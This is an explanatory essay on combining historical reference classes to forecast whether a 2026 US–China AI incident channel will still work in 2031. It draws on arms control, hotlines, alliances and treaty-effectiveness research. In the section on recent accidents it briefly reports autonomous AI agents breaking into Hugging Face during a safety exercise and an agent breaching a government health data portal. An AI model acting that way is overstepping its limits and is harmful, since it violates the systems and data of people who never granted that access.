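# Combining Historical Reference Classes to Forecast How Long an AI Agreement Will Last

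## Forecasting how long an AI agreement will last

To estimate how long an international agreement will last, forecasters commonly start from the share of similar past agreements that were still in place after five or ten years. The set of past cases they use is called a reference class. Choosing one for agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) is hard because states have made few such agreements, most of them recent. The substitutes come from arms control, environmental treaties, export controls, non-binding pledges and hotlines between great powers, and they give different estimates. Combining historical reference classes means deciding how much weight to give each class, then merging the estimates into a single probability.

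An arrangement between the United States and China gives the method something definite to work on.

### The US–China arrangement of September 2026

Xi Jinping, China's president, paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The White House published a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on 26 September. Both contain the same two commitments on AI. The governments will hold a dialogue to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and they will establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents (the incident channel). The AI item is seventh of eight on the Chinese list.

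The American and Chinese texts differ slightly in wording. The American text, which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reproduces in part, uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese text uses AI. President Trump prefers the American term, and the White House added that both leaders had agreed to use it. China's foreign ministry went only as far as respecting the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, while the Chinese ministry promised it "in" November. It matters more to a forecaster that, in both texts, the two governments undertook to establish a channel but did not announce that one was open.

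Recent accidents explain much of the interest. Reuters reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents ran on models from the American company OpenAI, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, mentioned both cases in its report on the planned channel. In November, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argued for a hotline in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saying that if such agents got into Chinese or American infrastructure, each government would need a way to assure the other that it had not ordered an attack.

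Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out within hours that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, said in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the word could cover a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI or a market crash. He also asked who sits at each end of the channel. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that no public statement named the staff or described what would follow an alert.

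Specialists do not fully agree on which AI incidents the United States and China should report to each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Only then could they agree on a threshold for telling each other, and technical staff would have to run the exchange. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson included both research accidents and deliberate attacks using AI. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of design recommendations, would include misuse by non-state actors but leave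 to other channels any clearly adversarial incident that one side attributes to the other state. The scope probably affects how long the channel lasts, because neither side would have much reason to abandon a channel limited to shared problems. A channel that also carried accusations of state attack would be exposed to the two countries' most serious disputes.

AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported on 14 November that the two sides were to settle details at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. The article does not mention the incident channel, but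 it reports that the two sides agreed to map out an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan, according to the news analysis *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. Asked what minimal meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* from iDNES.cz. Bessent later told CNBC there was a further understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds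 that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

On this evidence, a forecaster in late November 2026 could not assume that the line was open. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 (G20) summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so the terms could still change quickly.

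### The forecast question

Will the incident channel still be working on 25 September 2031, five years after the announcement? It counts as working if officials staff both ends and a message from one side gets an answer from the other. This test is stricter than asking whether the agreement still officially exists, but it doesn't require proof that the agreement has prevented any harm.

A channel that never opens counts as a "no". A list of past hotlines includes only those that were built, so their survival rate overstates the chance that a hotline two governments have only promised will last. A forecaster has to account separately for the chance that the channel never opens.

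A hypothetical treaty on training frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, would require states to accept burdensome limits that a rival might secretly evade, whereas the incident channel requires little beyond messages. Chan told AFP that any arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Inside view and outside view

Suppose a woman opens a bakery and her brother wonders whether it will still be in business in five years. He can consider details of the bakery itself, such as its excellent bread, its high rent, and the supermarket about to open across the road. A forecast based on such details is called an inside view.

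He can also put the details aside and ask how other bakeries have fared. Suppose twenty bakeries opened in the town between ten and fifteen years ago, and nine of them were still open five years later. These bakeries are his reference class, a set of past cases that he treats as similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to inform his forecast. Nine out of twenty, or 45 per cent, is the base rate, the share of cases in the class in which a given outcome occurred over a given period. A forecast that starts from the base rate is called an outside view.

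The period matters as much as the outcome. A bakery that opened last spring is not yet evidence about five-year survival, however busy it looks, so he would be wrong to count it as either a survival or a failure.

Most careful forecasters use both views, starting from the base rate and then adjusting up or down for whatever is unusual about the case. Starting with the base rate guards against the common error of being swayed too much by details. The owners of the eleven bakeries that closed also thought they had good bread and sensible plans, and a brother who listened only to their plans would have expected nearly all of the bakeries to survive.

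There are also persuasive details both for and against the incident channel lasting. Both governments have reason to fear that the other will mistake an accident for an attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the summit's emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The presidents also get on well. In Shenzhen Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a new US presidential term begins in January 2029, well within the five years.

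Triolo thought that an incident channel could remain useful in periods of high tension, but that its durability would depend on how the governments protect the sensitive information each wants to keep secret. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can bear. In his view, China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect the day the presidents met in Shenzhen.

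Adding to both lists would not bring an analyst closer to a probability. Only past cases can show how often friendly presidents create channels that outlast their terms, or how often a dispute over exports closes a channel unrelated to exports.

### Why AI agreements cannot supply their own base rate

The most obvious reference class, earlier US–China arrangements on AI, contains very few cases. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) reports that the two governments recognised the need for formal talks in November 2023 and held the first official bilateral dialogue in Geneva six months later, with modest results. Later in 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*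 describes this as the only concrete bilateral understanding on AI when it was written. The same analysis notes that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of US administration.

Nothing official followed until 2026. In May, the two presidents agreed in Beijing to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described the talks planned for September as the first official AI dialogue under Trump. The two teams held the talks just before the Washington summit, alongside trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

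US–China arrangements on AI are too recent to give a useful base rate for five-year survival. The oldest dialogue began in May 2024, so none can reach its fifth anniversary before May 2029. Only the Geneva channel has a known outcome on this question, and it failed. A single case can only give a base rate of zero or 100 per cent, and no sensible forecaster believes the new channel's chance of survival is zero. The Geneva case is still useful because it shows one way such a channel can end.

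Adding multilateral declarations on AI to the list would not help much. A declaration of principles sets up no communication line that a party could stop answering, so its survival is a different event from the one being forecast.

Forecasters borrow from fields with longer histories. They assume that whatever made agreements last or fail there, such as the burden of complying or relations between the parties, will affect AI agreements in roughly the same way. This assumption is reasonable for some reference classes and doubtful for others, and the parties may disagree about which class their agreement belongs to. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China treated the 2024 talks somewhat like past climate dialogues, as a technical discussion that also helped to steady the relationship, while Washington approached them as a specialised channel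 for managing risk.

At least four classes look reasonable for the incident channel before anyone has counted a case, and a forecaster would come away from each with a different expectation:

- Hotlines between great powers. Some commentators already liken the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, as Berkowitz noted. Such a line costs little to keep and would be most valuable in a crisis, so a forecaster would expect it to be there in 2031, though perhaps seldom in use.
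- Recurring safety talks between the US and Chinese militaries. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, take the two countries' Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as their model. They conclude that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. The expectation is a conditional yes, and the condition is a routine that the September texts do not set out.
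- Dialogues that serve as a pillar of the wider relationship, as the climate talks did. A forecaster would expect the channel to last while both governments want good relations, and to lapse when they quarrel or when a new administration has other priorities.
- Non-binding pledges from summits. Nobody needs to renounce a pledge of this kind, so the words would probably still stand in 2031, with no assurance that anyone had ever connected the line.

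## The reference class problem and "reference class tennis"

The incident channel fits all four of those classes to some degree, which raises what philosophers call the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes, the outcome is more frequent in some than in others, and the frequencies give no basis for choosing one class.

### From Venn to Hájek

The English logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should go. Both figures can be correct, and studying more Englishmen or more people with tuberculosis would make each figure more precise without settling the question. His doctor needs data on Englishmen with tuberculosis, which may not exist.

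Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century German philosopher who defined probability as the frequency of an outcome in a long series of cases, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. A narrower class takes account of more of what the doctor knows about Smith, but the doctor can't keep narrowing it until only Smith is left, because the statistics would no longer be reliable.

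The rule breaks down when two narrow classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate this with an old puzzle about a rodeo. Of a thousand people who attended, only ten paid. Ten of the crowd were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 per cent if he counts as a member of the crowd, 10 per cent as a Scout and 33 per cent as a Canadian. (Read strictly, the numbers give him away: nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person is both, and only ten people paid. Real records seldom overlap so helpfully.)

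It is tempting to blame Reichenbach's definition, since a frequency obviously needs a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the rival definitions do no better:

- On the classical account, probability is a share of equally possible cases, so the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities.
- On the logical account, it is the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence one includes.
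- On the propensity account, it is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome, so it depends on how one describes the set-up.
- On the subjective account, it is a person's degree of belief. If any consistent belief will do, the problem disappears, but so does the guidance. If beliefs must match known frequencies, someone has to choose which frequencies.

Hájek's answer was to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that Smith benefits given that he is English and the chance given that he is consumptive are correct answers to different questions, and there is no further fact about "the" probability. He conceded that this leaves the practical problem unsolved, because Smith still has to decide which of the two should guide him. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine, arguing that the real difficulty is determining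 which objective considerations ought to constrain a person's beliefs. A forecaster who calls her 60 per cent "just a degree of belief" still has to explain how she arrived at it.

### Narrow classes and small samples

Suppose someone wants to use a list of past agreements to estimate how likely the hypothetical treaty on training frontier AI is to survive five years. The counts below are invented to show the arithmetic. The last column gives a 95 per cent interval by Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate which underlying rates are compatible with a small sample.

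| Class | Cases | In force after five years | Rate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All security agreements | 200 | 140 | 70% | 63–76% |
| Agreements between nuclear rivals | 30 | 18 | 60% | 42–75% |
| Agreements limiting a technology, any parties | 25 | 10 | 40% | 23–59% |
| Agreements between nuclear rivals limiting a technology | 8 | 3 | 38% | 14–69% |
| The same, with on-site inspections | 2 | 2 | 100% | 34–100% |

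The broadest class gives a precise rate, but most of its 200 agreements may have little in common with a treaty on AI training. The class of eight is much closer to the treaty, but its range is so wide that it includes both 40 and 60 per cent. Narrowing the class usually reduces the error from using unlike cases, which statisticians call bias, but increases the error from using few cases, which they call variance. The range shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many, and forecasters cannot create more historical cases.

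Reichenbach's rule doesn't settle this, because it leaves "reliable" undefined. A forecaster who accepts eight cases gets 38 per cent. One who insists on at least twenty has two candidate classes, which give 60 and 40 per cent, and neither is a subset of the other. One who insists on a perfect match has no cases, since no state has signed a treaty limiting AI training.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the reference class problem is less serious for people who make many forecasts of the same kind. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will return within twelve weeks. Both match the records on average but disagree about a large group of patients. The hospital can treat that group as a new reference class and check how many of them returned. At least one model must be wrong about the group, so the hospital can correct it and repeat the check until little disagreement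 remains. The method needs a large group with known outcomes, which a single incident channel doesn't have. Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for individual predictions.

### Where the phrase came from

The case for outside views rests partly on a story that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman retold in a 2023 interview, excerpted on the economics blog Conversable Economist. About fifty years earlier, he and some colleagues at the Hebrew University were writing a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. He asked each of them to write down privately how long the group would take to submit it, and all the answers fell between eighteen months and two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 per cent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven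 or eight years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

In October 2005 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether this sort of reasoning could show when advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, said it could not. He argued that the textbook team had an obvious class to consult, whereas people who assemble a class after posing the question tend to collect cases that suit the answer they already have in mind. Hanson (2005), replying under the same subject line, thought this far too strict. He had suggested taking all the occasions on which someone predicted an event unlike anything before it and counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky called that class biased too, and asked why one shouldn't use the predictions of people whose names end in N.

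Hanson later built a reference class from the history of economic growth. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum, he described a few eras of growth, each with a steady doubling time and each replaced by a much faster one. By his figures, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years or so, while the industrial economy came to double about every 15 years. Extrapolating, he expected the next era's economy to double every week or two.

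The metaphor was in use by November 2009, when Yudkowsky commented on how many disputes on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, ended "in a game of reference class tennis". In such disputes, each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own position. He was responding to *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009), a blogger's essay that uses climate scientists as an example. If they are placed in the class of mainstream science, they are very probably right, but taw thought the odds were much lower if they are placed in the class of highly politicised science or of scientists who predict doom. He could not see how to show that any of these classes was the correct one.

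Yudkowsky described the game at length the following February. Hanson placed self-improving AI among the growth eras, while Taw placed it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, whose success rate he put at zero. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, which suggest that assuming continuity is foolish. He was annoyed that whichever future arrived, somebody could say afterwards that it had obviously belonged to the class that matched it.

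### Does the outside view settle an argument?

Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, objected to using a base rate to end a discussion. That reasoning has four steps, and the dispute with Hanson involves each of them.

1. People who ask how similar past cases turned out forecast better than people who think through the details. The experiments behind this are simple. Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it, which is also when they said they had finished earlier ones. Yudkowsky accepted these results. He objected to stretching them, because each student was predicting a task that the same person had done many times.

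2. The case in hand has a reference class that works in the same way. Yudkowsky compared the homework forecast to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already yielded hundreds. The invention of farming and the invention of self-improving AI, he thought, do not come from one barrel. Hanson had answered this in 2005. Comparisons can be useful without being repeated draws from a single source, he wrote, and the paper that prompted the exchange had itself warned that people treat their decisions as unique even when relevant statistics are available.

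3. The forecaster did not choose the class for its answer. Yudkowsky doubted this most of all. In disputes about the distant future, he suspected, people search for a class that supports a conclusion they already hold, and the label "outside view" then hides whatever reasoning produced the conclusion. Hanson agreed that discarding cases because of their effect on the result biases it, but he regarded this as a risk in any method.

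4. Once the base rate is known, thinking about details will make the forecast worse, so the discussion should stop. The homework studies support stopping when the matter is homework. Yudkowsky saw nothing that carried this advice over to AI. Hanson protested that he had never tried to stop anyone. He had warned that a certain kind of argument tends to be weak, and he had gone on debating the subject for long after his forecast.

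Hanson's best point is a modest one from 2005, that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually an improvement. He compared this to the success of simple linear formulas against expert intuition. The evidence for those formulas comes mostly from repeated judgements with clear outcomes, where nobody needs to argue about the reference class. It gives some reason to start a treaty forecast from a base rate, but much less reason to refuse to discuss which base rate to use.

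### Rules for invoking a class

Yudkowsky would rely on a reference class only if the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another, and similar forces are at work in all of them. He called anything looser analogy. This condition is hard to meet for the incident channel. Cold War hotlines connected governments that controlled their own missiles, whereas an AI incident may begin inside a private company that neither government is watching closely. On this feature the hotlines resemble one another more than any of them resembles the channel, so they would count only as analogies, and the same is probably true of most other available classes.

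This warning is useful, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because whether the channel is "more unlike" depends on which features one compares. In cost to the parties, for instance, it resembles an ordinary hotline. The condition also doesn't help someone who needs a numerical forecast. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and make only weak, vague predictions. That approach is defensible for the arrival of AI but awkward for a yes-or-no question about September 2031.

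Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, proposed in 2021 that people stop using the phrase "outside view". According to *Inside/Outside View*, LessWrong's reference page on the subject, he thought its meaning had expanded too much and wanted more precise terms in its place. The phrase had come to cover much looser habits of thought, which gained undue credibility from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. A forecast about an AI agreement can easily follow his advice by citing "the five-year survival rate of hotlines between nuclear powers", which a critic can check, instead of saying "on the outside view, it will last".

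In *Multitudinous outside views* (Manheim 2020), David Manheim, an experienced forecaster, disputed the idea that a question has a single correct reference class. His example was how long Kim Jong-un would live. Male life expectancy in North Korea was 68, but Kim's brother had died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seemed a better class, and dictators of small nuclear states who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi seemed better still, but Kim is the only member of that class. Manheim concluded that forecasters always start with a model of the world, which determines the class they choose. A demographer and a political scientist will look up different tables because they have different ideas of what kills dictators. He recommended consulting several models, and when a reader pointed him to a 2013 post, *Model combination and adjustment*, he agreed that it had already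 covered nearly everything he wanted to say.

When asked how to choose a reference class, Kahneman deferred to Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in large projects, who he thought would say to pick more than one. If their statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right. If they conflict, "you need to do some more thinking". Similar statistics are weaker evidence when the classes share members, since the same dozen US–Soviet agreements could appear in three of them. Conflicting statistics can be more informative than similar ones, because they prompt the forecaster to look for the feature that separates the classes, which may be what determines how long agreements last.

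### A rally over the incident channel

An optimist expects the channel to be working in 2031 and cites hotlines, since the one that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 outlasted the Soviet Union. A pessimist replies that the US–Russian treaties that have collapsed since 2000 are a better guide, because they too were between two nuclear powers that distrusted each other. The optimist says those treaties limited weapons, so leaving them could bring a military gain, whereas nobody gains much by disconnecting a hotline. The pessimist then cites US–China contacts on AI, since the Geneva talks didn't continue after a change of president. The optimist objects that those were meetings, not a line, and brings up the maritime talks between the two militaries. The pessimist answers that ships meet at sea all the time, while a grave AI incident may not happen for years.

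Each of these replies is fair, since it points to a real similarity and dismisses the previous class because of a real difference. The exchange could go on indefinitely, and it makes progress only if the participants ask what ended or preserved the agreements they cite. The treaties imposed limits that a government could come to resent. The channel imposes none, so the treaties are a poor guide to the channel and a much better guide to the treaty on AI training. The hotlines are a reasonable guide to whether a line stays connected once it exists, but not to whether this one will open. The Geneva talks are more relevant to that question, though they are a single case.

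That judgement is an inside view about causes. The pessimist could dispute it by arguing, for example, that agreements end when relations worsen, whatever their terms. But the two would then be arguing about a claim that the historical record could support or undermine, such as that undemanding agreements outlast demanding ones between the same two rivals.

### Choosing classes in advance

Taw saw one way out of the game, which was for the parties to agree on classes beforehand, as planners can when they forecast the cost of public works. For agreements between states, forecasters can do the equivalent by writing down the classes before looking up their rates. This stops them from trying several classes and keeping the one with the most convenient rate. It works less well if they already have a fair idea of the rates, and anyone who follows arms control knows that the famous hotline lasted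 and many of the treaties didn't. Having the optimist and the pessimist settle the list together partly solves this, since each will resist the other's favourites, but it doesn't help if they share a blind spot.

Publishing the inclusion rule guards against a different abuse, the quiet omission of awkward cases. If the rule admits every direct line that two nuclear-armed governments set up by written agreement after 1960, a critic can notice when a failed line is missing. But Yudkowsky's 2005 objection that each item on a list of criteria is a fresh opportunity for bias applies here. The forecaster still has to decide whether to include unwritten arrangements, military lines as well as leaders' lines, lines between rivals without nuclear weapons, and lines with three parties, and whether to start in 1960 or 1990. These five choices, with two options each, allow 2⁵ = 32 different classes,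 and a motivated forecaster can find a respectable reason for any of them.

He also said that a safer source is a statistical paper or an expert already able to report what happened the last dozen times somebody tried much the same thing. A list compiled for another purpose can't have been shaped to fit the present question, but it may omit the cases a forecaster needs. A database of treaties, for example, may not include a telephone line that two defence ministries arranged by exchanging letters.

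The last remedy is to report every class considered, with its rate. If the estimates run from, say, 30 to 90 per cent, readers can see the whole range, and nobody can pass off the top of it as "the" historical record. Two problems remain. A forecaster can pad the list with near-copies, such as leaders' hotlines, nuclear hotlines and Cold War hotlines, so that one opinion looks like three. A forecaster also can't report classes that never came to mind. One reader of Manheim's post observed that the classes that occur to forecasters depend on their past experience, and concluded that they should be less certain about how they weigh them. Manheim doubted that weights were the right answer, though he thought them better than nothing, and wanted a causal model first.

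Even with a fixed list and published rules, forecasters can still disagree about what counts as "survived". Suppose a line is still connected in its fifth year but the last three test calls went unanswered. An optimist can score it as a success and a pessimist as a failure, even though both use the same class and the same rules.

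## Formal survival, compliance and effectiveness

When the optimist and the pessimist score the same unanswered test calls differently, they are answering different questions. The optimist is asking whether the agreement still exists, and the pessimist whether the parties are keeping to it. Neither has asked whether it makes any difference. These are three separate outcomes, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

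- Formal survival means that the agreement is still legally or officially in being. It has not expired, and nobody has ended or renounced it. Official documents usually settle the matter.
- Compliance means that the parties do what the agreement requires. Checking it takes information about their conduct, which they may hide.
- Effectiveness means that the agreement changes behaviour or outcomes compared with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the world without the agreement, so any answer is an estimate.

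Compliance and effectiveness can diverge widely, as Raustiala (2000) showed in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* with the examples of whaling quotas and speed limits. For most of their history, international whaling quotas roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance looked nearly perfect but the quotas changed almost nothing. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. By contrast, most drivers break speed limits but still drive more slowly than they would without them. When Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months.

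Compliance can also be accidental. After the Soviet Union collapsed, output fell so far that its successor states met many of their pollution commitments without trying.

### Three agreements that score differently

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped draft it and joined at the start, while building a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

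No member left the convention over the violation, and lawyers still build on its text. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, an article on screening orders for synthetic DNA, treats it as an existing legal foundation for screening rules. The convention therefore clearly survived formally, but one of its most powerful members did not comply for at least the first seventeen years. Its effectiveness is harder to judge. The United States had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty did not cause that decision, and nobody knows how many other governments would have started programmes without it.

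SALT II, a US–Soviet treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, has nearly the opposite record. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, but Carter asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and it never entered into force. Both governments still kept to its main limits for years, each on condition that the other did so, although Washington accused Moscow of breaking several provisions. In 1985 the United States took an ageing missile submarine out of service to stay within the limits. It deliberately exceeded them in November 1986, almost a year after the treaty would have expired.

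SALT II never entered into force, so a list of treaties in force would omit it, but a study of compliance could credit it with about seven years of mostly good compliance. It scores poorly on effectiveness, even though the United States dismantled a missile submarine to stay within its limits. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) calculated that its terms allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both sides had been planning similar growth.

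A party can also stop performing a treaty without leaving it. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, signed in 1990, capped the tanks, artillery and aircraft that each country could keep on the continent. Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and stopped sending data and receiving inspectors, but did not complete its withdrawal until November 2023. For almost sixteen years it was a member on paper. (Russia also suspended New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023.)

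Suspension makes compliance difficult to score. Under the general law of treaties, a valid suspension releases a party from its duties while it lasts, so a researcher would record either no violations or one every year, depending on whether they accept the suspension as valid. The case for recording violations is stronger because the 1990 treaty had a clause for withdrawal and none for suspension, but careful researchers could still score the same sixteen years in opposite ways.

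### The running question in three versions

The question about the incident channel also splits into three. Each version asks about the position on 25 September 2031:

1. Formal survival: will both governments have refrained from ending or renouncing the arrangement they announced in September 2026?
2. Compliance: will officials staff both ends of the channel, and will a message from one side get an answer from the other?
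3. Effectiveness: will a message through the channel have led either government, at any time since 2026, to act differently in an AI incident from how it would otherwise have acted?

The second version is the original forecast question. It goes slightly beyond the September texts, which did not mention staff or replies, although a channel that nobody answers would hardly count as a working channel. If the governments later agree that each must report certain incidents, compliance will become a harder test, because officials could answer every call promptly and still be in breach by not reporting an accident.

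The table shows how some possible histories would resolve the three versions.

| What happens by September 2031 | Formal survival | Compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks on the details stall, and neither government mentions the channel again | Yes | No | No |
| The line opens and officials answer every test call, but no serious incident occurs | Yes | Yes | No |
| A call in 2028 prevents a retaliatory cyberattack, and one government closes the line in 2030 during a trade dispute | No | No | Yes |
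| One government renounces the arrangement, but technical staff on both sides go on answering messages | No | Yes | Depends on what the messages achieve |

The second row may slightly understate the channel's usefulness. Two governments that know they can reach each other may be calmer in a crisis even if neither uses the channel, and the third version of the question would miss that effect. A broader version would include it, but no one could then resolve the question with any confidence.

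The versions also need different judges. Anyone can check whether a government has renounced the channel. Governments may keep secret whether officials answer it, though a forecaster could settle for public statements by both sides. Historians would have to judge whether a message changed a decision, and they may not see the documents for thirty years.

### What happens when someone tests a promise

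The Soviet case shows that a good compliance record in quiet years may mean little. Military alliances provide a more demanding record because war tests the promise, and it is usually obvious whether the allies came to help.

Early estimates of alliance reliability were low, with one much-cited count suggesting that states kept their promises only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, suspected that researchers had been counting states as breaking promises they had never made. Many alliance treaties apply only to attacks by a named country or to wars in a particular region, and many don't require anyone to fight. If two states promise to help each other against Germany, for instance, neither breaks its promise by staying out of the other's war in Asia. When the three researchers compared what each state did with what its treaty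 required, they found that alliances were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time.

Their data ended in 1944. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, 2018) updated the data to cover 1816 to 2003. It found that states had honoured their commitments only 50 per cent of the time, with a rate of 66 per cent before 1945 and 22 per cent afterwards.

These figures show roughly where the disagreement comes from. The two studies differ by 24.5 percentage points. Over nearly the same years, before 1945, they differ by 8.5 points, which must come from the revised data and how each team coded the cases. The remaining 16 points, about two-thirds of the gap, come from adding the years after 1945 rather than from any dispute about what counts as keeping a promise.

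A later paper, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, nonetheless shows how much definitions matter by giving separate estimates for whole alliances and for individual allies. Suppose ten states promise to defend one another, one is attacked, and eight of the other nine send troops. The compliance rate is 89 per cent if counted by ally, but could be zero if counted by alliance and every member must do its part. The paper estimates that, over two hundred years, states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances whose obligations were triggered by a war.

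It also confirms that reliability fell after the Second World War, especially in alliances with many members, but adds that a few closely related cases account for the low figure in that group. If several failures arose from the same few quarrels, they are closer to two or three independent pieces of evidence than to a dozen. That is a reason to treat the 22 per cent with some caution, but not to ignore it.

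A more basic objection is that all these rates are likely to understate how reliable alliances are overall. Alliances are meant to discourage attack, but the wars they prevent never enter the data. An aggressor will tend to attack states whose allies it expects to stay out, so the wars that do occur are likely to test the weaker promises.

*Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) examines a recent study's finding that the United States had fulfilled none of its alliance commitments since 1945. Most of those alliances nevertheless endured, and many governments still rely on them, which Storm takes as a reason to re-examine the assumptions behind the usual research design. The same set of agreements thus has a very high rate of formal survival and a measured compliance rate of zero.

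Alliances are only a loose guide to the incident channel because joining a war is about the most demanding thing one state can ask of another, while answering a message takes almost no effort. The alliance rates are therefore probably too low for the second version of the question. They may be more accurate for a duty to report incidents honestly, which could require a government to admit, when it had most reason to stay silent, that an American or Chinese company had lost control of its software.

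### Whether treaties change anything

To measure a treaty's effectiveness, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They usually compare countries that joined with countries that didn't, or the same countries before and after joining. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) collected studies of this kind from as many fields as they could in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 were good enough and reported their results in enough detail to include in a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the findings of separate studies. Those 82 studies provided 199 estimates covering 53 treaties.

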